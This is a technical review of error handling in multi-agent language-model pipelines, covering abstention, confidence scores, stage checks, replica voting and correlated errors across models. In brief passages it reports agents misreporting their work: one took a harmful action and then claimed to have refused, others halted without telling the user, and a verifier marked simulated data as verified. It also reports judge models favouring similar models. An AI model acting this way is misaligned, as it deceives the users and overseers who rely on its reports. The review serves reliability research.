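In 68 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error that had been recorded before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. A separate check of this evidence would therefore often find signs of an error.

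### Abstention

The model could also decide when to halt. One obstacle is how developers grade models. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Nature* in April 2026 that tests which reward only accuracy encourage guessing, because a guess never scores worse than an abstention. They propose stating a threshold t in the prompt and scoring a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. If the model has probability p of being right, answering scores p on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than t.

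The same rule can reflect how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, a threshold of t implies a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which is 3 at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. In principle, the owner could make the pipeline more or less cautious by changing one number in the prompt.

In practice, the threshold stated in the prompt has little effect on how often small models abstain. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A line telling the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by less than one percentage point. The threshold still had little effect when the prompt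 stated the probability that the model's answer was correct. Moon notes that the four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more at higher thresholds, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research. Each question included an option to abstain and was asked twice, once with the right answer listed and once with a wrong answer in its place. When the right answer was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. The small increase is partly understandable, because a model that doesn't know a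 finding can't tell whether it is on the list. Still, switching models could greatly change how often a pipeline halts without making the halts much better targeted.

Agents that use tools have similar trouble. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should do and one that it should decline, for example because two records conflict. The models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest case, with both tasks right in only 28% of pairs, and pipelines that combine several sources will meet it often.

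In 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it avoided the harmful action but never told the user. Such a halt lacks the failure status property, and the next stage may treat the silence as success. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. Among the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, 74% came after the agent had received the sign in a tool's output.

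The wording of a question also affects how often models give false answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that don't exist. They gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. An extraction stage might therefore do better if it asks whether the filing states a figure before asking for the figure. This is easy to try, although the test used fairly small models and didn't involve documents.

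### Confidence and agreement

A program can compute a confidence score and halt when the score is low, instead of leaving the decision to the model. The simplest score is the confidence a model states when asked. Another, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. A third is self-consistency, the share of repeated samples that give the most common answer.

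Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, audited self-consistency using 265,000 samples. Participants in a graduate computer science course put questions to three OpenAI models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Answers with more agreement were correct more often, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

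Suppose a pipeline halts whenever fewer than 80% of the samples agree. Ding's figures for GPQA then imply roughly these error rates for the check:

| Model | Answers passed | Passed answers that are wrong | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | 42% | 38% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% | 47% | 24% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 39% | 27% |
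| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 71% | 17% |

The largest model was the most consistent but no more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini, so agreement was least useful as a warning for that model. A smaller test of Claude models had similar results, with 20% of Sonnet 4.6's answers and 36% of Opus 4.7's wrong among those with at least 80% agreement.

GPQA is deliberately hard and a few of its answer keys may be wrong, so the audit is no reason to expect half of the unanimous answers in a document pipeline to be false. The GPT models are also old. The audit still shows that high agreement can't replace a measured error rate.

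The other scores did no better. On 50 GPQA questions with gpt-4.1-mini, the correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to rank them. On the mathematics problems, the model gave a readable confidence figure for only 3 of 50, all close to 92%.

All these scores measure how strongly a model favours an answer, not whether the answer is true. They can detect a random error, because another sample probably won't repeat it, but not an error whose cause is present every time. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, so the retry that cleared almost all of Gray's software faults would fail on those questions.

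Agreement between repeated answers is a less reliable sign of correctness in a pipeline, because one agent's error can carry into every answer the next agent gives. If the Researcher passes on an incorrect figure of $71.2 billion, the Analyst can calculate the yearly rise fifty times and get the same wrong answer, 8.3%, every time. Only a check against something outside the model, such as the filing, can catch this error.

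Confidence scores can still be useful if code applies the threshold. Moon calibrated P(True) by comparing it with how often answers were right, then accepted only answers above the threshold. Raising the threshold could then never increase the number of answers, which instructions in the prompt did not guarantee. But a calibration made on one set of trivia questions transferred badly to another, where, at a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than offering the model the option "I abstain". A developer would have to calibrate on the pipeline's own documents, and probably again after each change of model.

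### A check at every stage

In the ten-thousand-document example, each of the five stages introduces an error into 2% of the error-free documents it receives. Suppose each stage has a check that catches 80% of new errors and stops 1% of the stage's correct outputs. Suppose also that stopped documents leave the pipeline and that no check catches errors from earlier stages. All of these rates are assumptions.

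Each stage correctly processes and passes on 97.02% (0.98 × 0.99) of the correct documents it receives. After five stages, about 86% (0.9702^5) remain.

| Stage | Right documents arriving | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 10,000 | 160 | 98 | 40 |
| Extract | 9,702 | 155 | 95 | 39 |
| Calculate | 9,413 | 151 | 92 | 38 |
| Draft | 9,132 | 146 | 89 | 37 |
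| Publish | 8,860 | 142 | 87 | 35 |
| Total | | 754 | 462 | 188 |

(Rounding again accounts for the odd unit.)

With the checks, the pipeline delivers about 8,596 correct documents and 188 silently wrong ones, and halts on 1,215. Without them, 961 documents are silently wrong. The checks reduce the share of wrong documents among those delivered from 9.6% to 2.1%, but 462 of the halts (38%) are false alarms.

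The single check before publication in the earlier example let through a similar number of wrong documents, 169, but it had a higher false alarm rate and so stopped 1,256 correct ones. If the stage checks stopped 5% of correct outputs instead of 1%, they would raise about 2,134 false alarms, and only 6,994 correct documents would get through.

If the catch rate for new errors fell to 50%, the number of silently wrong documents would rise from 188 to 471, while the number of correct documents delivered would stay the same. The owner would see fewer halts and might well mistake this for an improvement.

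### Testing the alarms

Wu tested each new check by breaking the system on purpose, because a broken check that never fires looks the same as a working one with nothing to find. These tests exposed checks that searched the code for a piece of text and found it in their own instructions. They also exposed the 67 empty checks, when a planted fault failed to set one of them off. Wu later planted 16 destructive faults, some based on past incidents and some on suspected weak points. The system caught all 16 only after Wu added more checks in response to the first run.

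Planted faults can also be used to estimate a check's miss rate, but a precise estimate takes many of them. If a check catches all 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. The faults should also resemble real ones, since a check that catches absurd percentages may miss a believable but wrong dollar amount. Measuring the false alarm rate takes a separate set of documents known to be correct.

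The halt needs testing as well as the check that triggers it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined the functions that agent frameworks provide for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. In its tests, several independently designed frameworks allowed restricted actions during a pause or after a cancellation, which developers assume can't happen. Such tests don't require a language model, so a developer can easily repeat them after every update.

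An alarm usually relies on a person to respond, and people stop paying attention when too many alarms are false. Suppose the reviewers in the example get used to false alarms and release 30% of the halted documents without reading them. About 226 wrong documents would then go out, more than doubling the number of silent errors to over 400. People also mute alarms. In Wu's system, a filter for quiet hours suppressed alerts about a nine-hour outage, including those on the emergency channel.

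Developers can make halts less work to handle by grouping them by cause. If one broken download caused all 160 errors detected at the retrieval stage, the owner needs one message that names the download and lists the documents to run again.

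## Running a step several times and comparing or voting

When a stage has no source document or rule to check an output against, it can give the same task to several replicas and compare their answers, as Schneider's fail-stop design did with processors.

A stage can use replicas in two ways. In compare and halt, it passes on an answer only if the replicas agree, so a disagreement causes a loud failure that someone has to deal with. In a majority vote, it passes on the answer that most replicas gave, which usually corrects an error but also hides it.

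### Comparing two replicas or voting among three

Let p be the probability that a replica gives a wrong answer. Suppose that replicas err independently and, as a worst case, that any two wrong answers are identical. The second assumption is very pessimistic for a dollar figure, which can be wrong in thousands of ways, but less so for a question with a few fixed options. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time.

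With two compared replicas, there are three possible outcomes:

- Both are right, with probability (1 − p)², and the stage passes on the right answer.
- One is right and one is wrong, with probability 2p(1 − p), and the stage halts.
- Both are wrong, with probability p², and the stage passes on a silent error.

Three voting replicas give a wrong result if at least two of them err. Exactly two err with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three err with probability p³. The sum is lower than p whenever p is below one half, but it is nearly three times the p² for a compared pair, because three replicas form three pairs that could err together.

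The ten-thousand-document example assumes that p is 2% at each of the five stages. A compared pair is then silently wrong 0.04% of the time and halts 3.92% of the time. A vote among three is wrong 0.118% of the time. The table also shows the results when each replica is a complete pipeline and the outputs are compared or voted on only at the end.

| Arrangement | Right | Silently wrong | Halted |
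|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at each stage | 9,039 | 961 | 0 |
| Two compared at each stage | 8,171 | 18 | 1,811 |
| Three voting at each stage | 9,941 | 59 | 0 |
| Two whole pipelines compared at the end | 8,171 | 92 | 1,737 |
| Three whole pipelines voting at the end | 9,741 | 259 | 0 |

Comparing at each stage leaves the fewest silent errors, but it stops 18% of the documents. At every halt, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so a single agent would have got the step right in about half of these cases. Voting lets about 40 more errors through but requires no work from the owner.

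Voting among replicas is more useful at every stage than only at the end. Suppose three copies of a five-stage pipeline run separately and vote on the final output. If one copy goes wrong at the first stage, it stays wrong, and a mistake by either of the others at any stage can then produce a wrong majority. Voting at every stage removes the first mistake before another can occur at a later stage.

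When two replicas disagree, the owner could also run a fresh pair, and repeat this until a pair agrees. If the errors are independent, about 21 documents are silently wrong and none halt, with an average of about 2.1 calls per stage. This produces fewer errors than the three-way vote and uses fewer calls.

All these figures depend heavily on the replicas making errors independently. If one error in ten were a common-mode error, shared by all the replicas at a stage, comparing would produce about 108 silent errors instead of 18, and voting about 147 instead of 59.

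A program must also be able to compare the replicas' outputs. This is easy when the output is an extracted figure. But two models almost never write the same paragraph word for word, so a drafting stage would halt on nearly every document unless the program compared only the names, dates and numbers in the drafts.

### Compare and halt with human reviewers

*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used compare and halt to transcribe French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906. Two models from different companies read each field, such as a doctor's address or consulting hours. If the models agree, the system accepts the reading. Otherwise, a person decides from the page. The models agreed on over 85% of 13,595 fields, which left roughly 2,000 for people to settle.

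Yi examined one page of about 380 fields more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 8.7% of the words wrong and Qwen3-VL-235B got 4.4% wrong. Yi multiplied the two rates and concluded that at most 0.4% of fields would contain an error made by both models. That bound is probably too low even if the models err independently, because a field often contains several words and is wrong if any of them is. The models disagreed on 18.4% of the fields, but they could have disagreed on at most 13.1% if their field error rates were 8.7% and 4.4%.

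To test the assumption that the models make errors independently, the method also has a person read a random sample of the fields where the models agreed. A pipeline that halts when models disagree needs a check like this, because it won't halt when they all make the same error.

Human reviewers also make mistakes in this arrangement, and one accidentally left every field of an entry blank. Yi had a second pair of models, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4, read the same page with a second reviewer, and then compared the two finished versions. After a final review of the differences, 0.3% of the words were still wrong. But the final reviewer was also the second pair's reviewer, so the two layers were not fully independent.

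### A million steps without an error

The best-known success of voting with language models is MAKER, which Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues describe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025). They used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, a single model producing the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost every time with more.

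MAKER assigns each agent a single move. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, both of which go to the next agent. The agent never sees the rest of the history, so it can't be confused by a long one.

Several agents attempt each move independently, and their answers count as votes. The system keeps collecting votes until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. When there are only two possible answers, requiring a lead of two is the same as running agents in pairs until both agents in a pair agree.

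Meyerson and colleagues analyse the case where the right answer competes with a single wrong one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second contains k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. This holds for every such pair of sequences, which gives:

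P(step right) = 1 / [1 + (p/(1 − p))^k]

For a task with s steps, all of which must be right:

P(task right) = [1 + (p/(1 − p))^k]^(−s)

To reach a target probability t for the whole task, k has to be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln(p/(1 − p))

rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose each agent errs on 0.2% of moves and the target is a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle. The logarithm in the numerator is about −16.83 and the one in the denominator is about −6.21, so their ratio is 2.71, which rounds up to k = 3. A lead of three gives a 99.2% chance of a perfect run, compared with 1.5% for a lead of two. Without voting, an agent would make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average.

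When errors are rare, the number of votes per step is close to k, so the run needs a little over three million valid answers. Adding one vote to the required lead makes an error about 500 times less likely in this example, so a task with a thousand times as many steps would need a lead of four instead of three. In general, k grows in proportion to ln s and the total cost in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps.

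This holds only if each agent does one step. An agent making 1,000 moves in a row at the same error rate would get them all right about 13.5% of the time, so the system would need many more attempts before correct sequences matched. In the analysis by Meyerson and colleagues, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent.

They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini because, of the proprietary models, it had the lowest projected cost for a 95% chance of success. More advanced reasoning models cost more and made errors on single moves at similar rates. With k = 3, the system got all 1,048,575 moves right.

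### Discarding suspicious answers

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To make them more so, Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted and asked for another, which they call red-flagging. This turns many value faults, where a bad answer is counted as a vote, into crash faults, where that vote is missing.

Long answers were a good warning sign of errors. The error rate was around 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, the units of text that models read and write. In one long answer, an agent treated a buried disk as free to move and so found three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there should have been only one. It kept reasoning without resolving the contradiction, at one point writing "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think", until it hit the length limit. The final run cut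 answers off at 750 tokens.

The researchers compared two parsers, which read the move and position out of an answer. One tried to repair common formatting mistakes, and the other rejected the answer. They counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, they would have found at most one or two such moves. With a high length limit they found many more, especially with the repairing parser. Rejecting long and malformed answers reduced the number.

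Red-flagging barely changed the overall error rate, since so few answers were long. It mainly helped by removing errors that tended to occur twice on the same move. Like the fallbacks in Wu's system, a repair tool meant to help did harm here because it turned a visible sign of trouble into normal-looking input.

Besides checking formatting, the strict parser rejected any answer whose new position did not contain every disk from 1 to 20 exactly once. This rule is specific to the puzzle and probably contributed to the perfect run.

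Some shared errors remained. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. Some agents misread which end of a list was the top of a stack and moved the same wrong disk, but they wrote it at opposite ends of the list. Votes had to match exactly, so the wrong votes were split between two answers. A few lines of code enforcing the puzzle's rules would have rejected both, since each left a larger disk on top of a smaller one.

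Before the full run, the researchers had tested two sets of answers on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that was wrong in both. This is limited evidence that the errors were independent. With errors on 0.2% of moves, the two sets would share only 0.04 errors on average by chance, so the test could have detected a strong tendency to repeat errors but not a mild one.

### Where step-by-step voting stops working

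Meyerson and colleagues state three requirements for the method. Someone has to divide the task into small steps, and in this experiment the researchers did that and also supplied the strategy. The system has to recognise when two answers are the same, which was easy here because each was a short list of numbers. On every step, the right answer has to be more likely than any particular wrong one.

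The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a low average error rate doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one step. Requiring a larger lead then makes that wrong answer more likely to win the vote. By the formula above, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n coloured checkers have to swap places along a one-dimensional board, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy and gave each model call a single move. In tests published in March 2026, OpenAI's o4-mini had these success rates over 50 runs:

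| Method | n = 11 (143 moves) | n = 12 (168 moves) | n = 13 (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| First-to-ahead-by-3 voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Voting helped a good deal at n = 11 but did not help at n = 13, even though the task was over 5,000 times shorter than the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi. From n = 12 upward, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few hard moves and nearly always right on the rest. Its error rate in the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks never exceeded 8% on any move.

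LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's method, first samples several independent answers for a move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If any differ, it has the model continue for eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. It discards continuations that contradict the moves already made and counts the rest as votes on the current move, until one answer leads by three. The model often gets a move right as part of a longer sequence even when it gets that move wrong in isolation. At n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting.

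Even unanimous answers were unreliable. At n = 17, GPT-5.2 gave 17 identical wrong answers often enough that LEAD would almost never have finished correctly, so the researchers raised the number of initial answers to 70 to make agreement on a wrong answer less likely.

Pushkin and Abbé's results are good evidence against relying on votes alone, but their voting baseline left out red-flagging, so it didn't test MAKER in full. They doubt that red-flagging would catch errors a model makes consistently, though it might have in this puzzle. On two of the hardest moves, o4-mini's main mistake was to drop a checker from a long row, which made the board too short. A parser as strict about checkers as MAKER's was about disks would have rejected that answer every time.

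Pai and Xian (September 2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested voting on only part of a pipeline. They had gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, in 196 dependent steps. One agent, the driver, kept track of four numbers and called a worker for each operation. When the workers were also language models, the system took the majority of three answers to each operation, which removed most of the workers' arithmetic errors. When a run still failed, the cause was almost always the driver, which had no replicas and sometimes copied a number wrongly. MAKER has no such driver because its agents also vote on the position of the disks.

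Tasks with less rigid answers have the same problem with consistent errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested voting among repeated samples from small models on hard science problems. For a Qwen model, accuracy stayed between 34.2% and 36.9%, even though voting made the result worse on most individual problems. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models voted on behalf of individual citizens, and Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of citizens. Five runs were no better than one for the group that the model represented worst.

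Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general version of MAKER on multiplication. Agents proposed ways of splitting the problem, voted on the proposals, solved the parts and voted again. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% for six-digit numbers. A person no longer had to supply the steps, but arithmetic still has one exact answer, so a program can check whether answers match. The method has not yet been shown to be as reliable on work such as reading filings and drafting reports.

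### A vote among three unequal models

MAKER's replicas all ran the same model. In November 2026, Tunctürk and colleagues reported a vote among three different models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in a test on nine chemical substances. The voter checked each hazard statement separately and kept it if a majority of the available models had returned it.

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 wrong readings. But GPT-5-mini alone would have given a perfect result. The researchers also estimated the chance of failure on a future page, assuming that 80% of pages list more than one hazard:

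| Arrangement | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Vote, calculated from the models' separate records | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from the voted results | 1.2% to 5.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |

The vote is clearly safer than either of the two weaker models but, on this evidence, no better than the best one, GPT-5-mini, which the other two can outvote. On pages with several hazards, Gemini failed 10% of the time and Qwen 43%. If the failures were independent and any two wrong models decided the result, a vote would improve on GPT-5-mini only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than about 8% of those pages.

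The same thing can happen with many more voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5% correctly. An owner considering adding replicas should therefore compare the vote with the best available model, not the average one. This requires a test set with known answers, which the owner also needs to identify the best model.

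The voter can also fail, and adding replicas doesn't prevent that. If v is the chance that the voter fails and F is the chance that at least two replicas fail, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)F, which is never less than v. With v at 5%, the estimated failure rate of the vote rises to between 8.3% and 10.8%, and the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini alone. A voter that only counts identical codes should rarely fail, but one that uses a language model to decide whether two paragraphs agree could easily fail 5% of the time.

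The only wrong result came from the voting rule. In one run for acetone, the call to Gemini failed with a server error, leaving two replicas, one of which omitted a correct hazard statement. The rule then kept only statements that both replicas reported, so it dropped that statement and raised no alarm. The pipeline could have detected the disagreement, but a vote between two replicas could not settle which was right, so the safe response would have been to halt.

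Nine substances are too few to settle how these arrangements compare. All of Gemini's errors came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, so the 267 usable readings amount to far fewer independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance once, the estimates for the vote and for the best model overlapped. Chance could also explain why Gemini and Qwen, the two weaker models, never failed on the same run, although about three shared failures would be expected if their errors were independent across runs. If one failing substance for Gemini and three for Qwen were picked at random from the seven with several hazards, there would be no overlap 57% of the time.

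### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim for voting in *The Six Sigma Agent*. They report 3.4 errors per million actions using agents that are wrong 5% of the time. That rate is the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing. Their system splits a task into small actions, has five agents attempt each one, and adds agents, up to 13, when the vote is close. They tested it on invoices, support tickets and contracts with GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.

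The claim depends on three assumptions: agents err independently, each is right more than half the time, and wrong agents don't systematically settle on the same wrong answer. Under these assumptions, the paper bounds the error rate by the probability that a majority of agents are wrong. For five agents that each err 5% of the time, this bound is about 0.12%, or 1,160 errors per million, close to the 1,100 the paper reports.

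The error rate for 13 agents seems to have been calculated rather than measured by counting errors. The paper's appendix says that its error rates follow directly from the binomial formula and gives 3.4 per million as the result. The formula gives about 1.0 per million, so the reported rate is closer to the industry target than to the correct result.

The rule for adding agents also prevents the system from reaching either number. The system accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes, so if four or all five of the first agents agree on a wrong answer, it accepts that answer without adding more agents. If each agent independently errs 5% of the time and the wrong answers coincide, this alone happens about 30 times per million actions. A three-to-two vote is exactly 60%, so under the stated rule the system would accept that too, although the paper describes such votes as a reason to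 add agents.

Correlation between errors matters even more. The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. Its formula for correlated errors puts the error rate at no more than (1 − ρ) times the independent rate plus ρ times p, where ρ is the correlation. With ρ at 0.08 and p at 5%, that bound is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the headline figure.

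Patel and colleagues conclude that their design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but they got this figure by rearranging the formula incorrectly. Solved correctly for 13 agents, the formula guarantees 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. The true error rate could be lower than the 4,000 that the formula allows, but the paper's mathematics can't show that it is.

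Adding agents has limited value when their errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) derives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is equivalent to, based on how much its vote share varies. With a correlation of 0.08, 13 voters are equivalent to between six and seven independent ones, and a group of any size is equivalent to at most 12.5. Because Patel and colleagues used three model families, most of the 13 votes would also come from repeat runs of a model already used. They measured a correlation of 0.18 between runs of the same model, even after varying the temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

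The voter in this system may also cause silent errors. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings. This correctly treats "$5M" and "$5,000,000" as the same answer, but it may well also group two sentences about Boeing that differ only in a figure, $71.2 billion in one and $63.1 billion in the other. A language model then chooses the best answer from the winning group, so a single model could determine which figure the pipeline uses.

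The system may still be a useful improvement on a single agent. In one of the paper's examples, close votes helped by prompting a person to review a security problem. But showing with 95% confidence that the true error rate is as low as the claimed 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 independently checked actions, even if none of them had errors.

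## How often different models make the same mistake

The tables for comparing and voting are based on the assumption that replicas err independently. Patel and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families, which would make them nearly independent. Most other studies have found average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.5, high enough that replicas share a large part of their errors.

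### A formula for shared errors

When two models answer the same questions, each model has a list of results, with 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one. The error correlation, ρ, is the ordinary statistical correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models get exactly the same questions wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use ρ to calculate false agreement, the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂, it is:

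p₁·p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁·p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. The rest, ρ times the square root, is the extra overlap from correlated errors. It equals the covariance of the two lists because the square root is the product of their standard deviations.

When a question has many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives an upper limit on a compared pair's silent errors.

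The overlap between two models' errors can't exceed the lower of their error rates. If the models err on 10% and 5% of questions, independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of questions. But if the better model errs only where the other one does, they share errors on 5%, ten times as many. Comparing their answers would expose 90% of the better model's errors if the errors were independent, and none in the worst case. Testing each model separately can't distinguish these cases, because the accuracy scores are the same in both.

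Even in the worst case, where the weaker model repeats every error the stronger model makes, the correlation is only 0.69, because the weaker model makes twice as many errors and so makes half of them alone. A correlation well below 1 can therefore still mean that the weaker model exposes none of the stronger model's errors.

### The example with half of the errors shared

In the ten-thousand-document example, each replica errs on an assumed 2% of documents at each stage. Suppose half of these errors are common-mode, so that every replica at the stage makes the same mistake on 1% of documents, and the other half are independent. The correlation between any two replicas' errors is then about 0.49.

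| Arrangement | Silently wrong, independent errors | Silently wrong, half shared | Halted, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at each stage | 961 | 961 | 0 |
| Two compared at each stage | 18 | 476 | 932 |
| Three voting at each stage | 59 | 505 | 0 |

Comparing and voting now remove only about half of the errors a single agent would make. More replicas would barely help, because a vote of any size gets the shared 1% wrong at every stage, and those errors alone spoil about 490 documents.

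The number of halts falls from 1,811 to 932 because replicas that share errors disagree less often. A low halt rate could therefore mean either that the replicas are accurate or that they make the same errors. Spot-checking delivered documents, as in Yi's method, can distinguish between the two. A sample of 200 would typically contain zero or one wrong document if errors were independent, and about ten if half the errors were shared.

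### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured shared errors using existing answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

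When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

Models could also agree because of a habit such as favouring the first option. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* tested this by matching one model's answers with another model's answers to different questions. Agreement on wrong options fell from 64–74% to 26–27%, so the agreement depends on the content of the question. Some wrong options may be more tempting than others, but that would still cause shared errors in a pipeline.

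More accurate models had more errors in common. In the regression for HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models did. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, higher accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company about 7, and a shared base architecture another 8.

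Models released under different company names can still make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

In the same study, 20 models also rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation between the models' actual errors is probably somewhat lower, because errors in the human ratings made all the models seem to err in the same direction.

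Newer and more specialised tests have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident wrong answers.

Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave two families of frontier models financial questions in several varied forms. Of the models' wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, with at least 80% agreement across the forms, and 77.7% of these were identical every time. Rewording a question and asking again would therefore have missed almost half of the errors. Both families had this problem.

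### Judges that share the writer's mistakes

A reviewer agent is a replica of a kind, because it often has to work out the answer in order to judge it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. They needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure is:

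κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models pick the same option on a question, calculated from the probability each model gives to every option. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

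Nine open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral series graded free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for the graded model's real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

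Kim and colleagues found a related bias on HELM when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This method overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A reviewer model that resembles the writer model in a pipeline will probably miss a larger share of errors than a test on unrelated errors would suggest.

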